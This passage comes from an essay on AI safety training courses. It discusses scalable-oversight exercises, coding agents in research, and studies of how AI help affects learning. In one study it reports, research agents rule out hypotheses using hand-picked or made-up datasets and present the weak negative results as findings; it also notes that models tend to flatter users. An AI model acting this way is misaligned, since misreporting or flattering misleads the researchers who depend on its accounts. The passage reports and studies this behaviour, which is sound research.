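In the May and June run, one participant asked whether ARENA should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities. ARENA said it took the comment seriously. But industry priorities are not a much better guide than ease of teaching, since companies can also overrate an agenda. Nine of the 26 participants named interpretability as their favourite part of the course, and one named evaluations. In January, 15 of 29 had chosen interpretability. Planning the syllabus around these preferences would restore the imbalance that O'Rourke and McDougall had set out to correct.

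ARENA's organisers had also planned in 2023 to give more attention to scalable oversight, mainly through projects at the end of the course. Three years later, it was still among the topics that participants most often asked ARENA to add, and some asked for debate. Scalable oversight is hard to turn into an exercise because it concerns tasks that people can't check, and a bootcamp exercise needs a checkable answer. A curriculum writer can get round this by withholding information from the participant who acts as judge. For example, two models read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it, and the participant has to decide which model is right without having read the story. The writer knows the answer, so the participant finds out within minutes whether the debate helped.

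## Whether writing the code by hand still matters when AI agents can do it

Most bootcamp exercises consist of writing code, and AI agents can now write much of it. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and responds to the results with little human help. If agents do most of the engineering in research, engineering skill becomes less valuable and knowing what to test becomes more so. A bootcamp might then spend five weeks teaching work that researchers increasingly leave to agents.

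### What agents can do in research

Anthropic reported in its June 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself* that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a share of code doesn't show who decided what the code should do. In July, OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this.

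Agents have also beaten human experts in several experiments, for example at using a weaker model to train a stronger one, a problem related to scalable oversight. But in these experiments a program could score every attempt, so the agents could keep trying variations until the score improved.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research with no such score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit. The researchers who wrote those submissions then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

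The agents had proposed directions much like those the original authors took. They then ruled out their own hypotheses using small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, although they finished with more than half the model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and never recommended acceptance. These reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

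Most of these are failures of tactical judgment, such as not seeing that a dataset is too small to answer a question or that it is time to start again. Bootcamps give some practice at such decisions, especially in capstones, so the experiment weakens the case for them less than the code figures do. The experiment could not test strategic judgment, because people had already chosen the questions.

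The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better, so assuming that agents will keep these weaknesses is a poor basis for choosing a course.

### Does delegating the code cost understanding?

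The most direct evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Only the AI group had an assistant in a sidebar, which could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

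The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic, which ran the study, had no commercial reason to want this result.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

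| Style of use | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, ended by delegating | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

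The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than those who had no AI, though the 86 per cent comes from only two people. This doesn't show that AI does no harm if people ask it for explanations. Participants chose their own style, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, and keen or able people may be the ones who ask. The comparison is also unfair because it sets the better-scoring half of the AI group against the whole of the other group.

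Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test, in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with unusual rules. Some worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent worked faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code.

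Everyone then had to extend their program using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, they did worse. Novices with an agent also submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it. So a bootcamp that lets participants use agents in their capstones can no longer treat a working program as evidence that its author understands it.

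*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Students with AI scored 89 per cent on their programming tasks, compared with 69 per cent for students without it, but they did worse on a quiz about the material, both straight afterwards and later. At the later quiz, 12 of the 29 AI users could not recall any of the code they had submitted, compared with 1 of the 26 others. Students can remember a line without understanding it, but someone who remembers none of their code is unlikely to suspect a particular line when a result looks odd.

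Using AI may also make people less persistent. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people solved fraction problems with GPT-5 available, then faced three more without it. They gave up more readily and did worse than people who had never had AI help. Solving fraction problems is very different from doing research, but researchers also need to keep going when they are stuck.

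### Studies that found no harm, or a benefit

The evidence from longer courses is less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming students published up to 2025. Where the final exam barred AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on average, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. This result is compatible with a modest harm or benefit, but not with an average harm as large as the 0.74 standard deviations that Shen and Tamkin found. Students on a course lasting weeks have time to go back over what they skipped. However, most of the pooled studies did not assign students at random, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

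Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more when they were allowed to use AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7 percentage points higher than the rest on a test taken without it, and still scored 4 points higher a week later. Most of them had used it to explain things. Those who had it write the essay for them submitted better work on the day, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later.

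The two kinds of task may explain some of the difference. A student who has a difficult passage explained still has to learn what it says, but an engineer who is given working code misses the practice that would have taught debugging. The instructions probably mattered too. Shen and Tamkin encouraged people to work as fast as they could, and half of those whose way of using the AI they classified relied on it heavily. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time limit and rewarded good performance, and only 9 per cent of the AI users mainly had it do the work.

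ARENA looks more like the first situation, because its fast pace gives participants who fall behind good reason to ask an agent for the answer. A survey course looks more like the second, at least while participants are reading. If they let a model write their one-page plan at the end, they miss the part of the course where they have to choose.

### Three ways to spend the time

One answer is to keep writing code by hand. Anthropic argues that people will need to catch errors in AI-written code, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and that getting painfully stuck is probably part of how they learn to do this. Balepur and colleagues similarly want understanding to count as a goal alongside finishing the task. For a bootcamp, this means keeping the exercises and perhaps turning off the agents. A participant who once forgot to handle the end of an episode when writing PPO knows to look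 for that mistake in an agent's version.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they tested people without AI, while a working researcher could ask a second agent to check the first. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers found many of the flaws, but no one decided that a flaw was fatal and the work had to start again. Writing PPO by hand may help a person make that decision, but none of the studies tested this. They show only that people who write code understand it better.

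It also isn't obvious how much code a person needs to write by hand. Bootcamp participants already rely on PyTorch for the calculus, and few people think they should write that themselves. A sensible rule might be to write code by hand once if a mistake in it would change the conclusion, and to let an agent do the rest. In the activation-patching exercise, the participant would write the formula for the score and the step that overwrites an activation, and the agent would draw the heat map.

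Nanda comes closest to the second answer, letting agents write the code and running more experiments. In his September 2025 guide, he told newcomers that it was a mistake to code without language models. He had seen the people he mentored get much better within about six months and thought better models explained a good part of the improvement. He still wanted beginners to code the basics, with plenty of help from a model as long as they could correctly explain the core of each technique afterwards.

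He also suggested ways of using models to learn:

- Give the model the paper or the library's source code along with the question, because it will be far more useful with them.
- Explain each technique to the model, with a review of the field for it to check against, and revise until it finds nothing wrong.
- Say that someone else wrote the explanation, since models tend to flatter the person they are talking to.
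- Have a model write exercises with empty functions and tests, a tip from someone he had mentored.

The last of these gives people at home something like a bootcamp exercise. Nanda thought models often did better than novices but did not easily beat experts. He expected this part of his advice to go out of date fast.

Using an agent would give a learner more experimental outcomes to learn from, but fewer than one might hope. Suppose coding takes two days of a four-day project and an agent cuts that to 0.4 days. The project now takes 2.4 days, so the learner can finish eight projects instead of five in a month of 20 working days. If the agent gets a quarter of them wrong and the learner doesn't notice, the learner will draw false lessons from two of the eight. Beginners may not save even that much time, since Shen and Tamkin's participants hardly saved any while learning a new library.

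This answer is a reason to choose a bootcamp with fewer set exercises and several small projects instead of one capstone. It is a stronger reason to choose mentored research, because a mentor can spot a result that is too good to be true.

The third answer is to spend the time on reading and choosing problems instead, which would favour survey courses. Kirgis and colleagues don't argue for this, but someone could easily infer from their results that if agents can do the engineering, people should do the rest. However, the agents already had good questions and sensible directions. They failed at deciding what evidence would be enough, and reading agendas teaches a person little about that. Choosing problems could also be automated, since a trained model is already better than experts at predicting which of two methods will win. The third answer is strongest for people who will direct research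 without carrying it out, such as grantmakers.

### How agents could change each course

Survey courses may gain more from agents than bootcamps do. An agent could probably run a small version of the probe experiment from Ngo's course overnight, and participants could compare the result with their predictions at the next meeting. Agents would also remove much of the trouble BlueDot's participants had with code in their projects. Participants would still need someone who could tell whether an experiment had worked, so a facilitator with research experience would matter more than before.

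Agentic coding workflows were among the topics that participants in the eighth run of the ARENA bootcamp most often asked it to add, although ARENA does not say how many asked. It has promised only to weigh the requests against its other plans.

ARENA could have participants practice checking an agent's work rather than teach them prompting, since a lesson on prompting would soon be out of date. Each pair would get a finished project by an agent, with code, graphs and a confident write-up, in which the instructors had planted one bug and one design flaw. The pair would have an afternoon to decide whether to believe the conclusion, and could use agents to help. If ARENA randomly assigned pairs to do this before or after writing PPO by hand, it would also learn whether writing the code makes people better at checking it.
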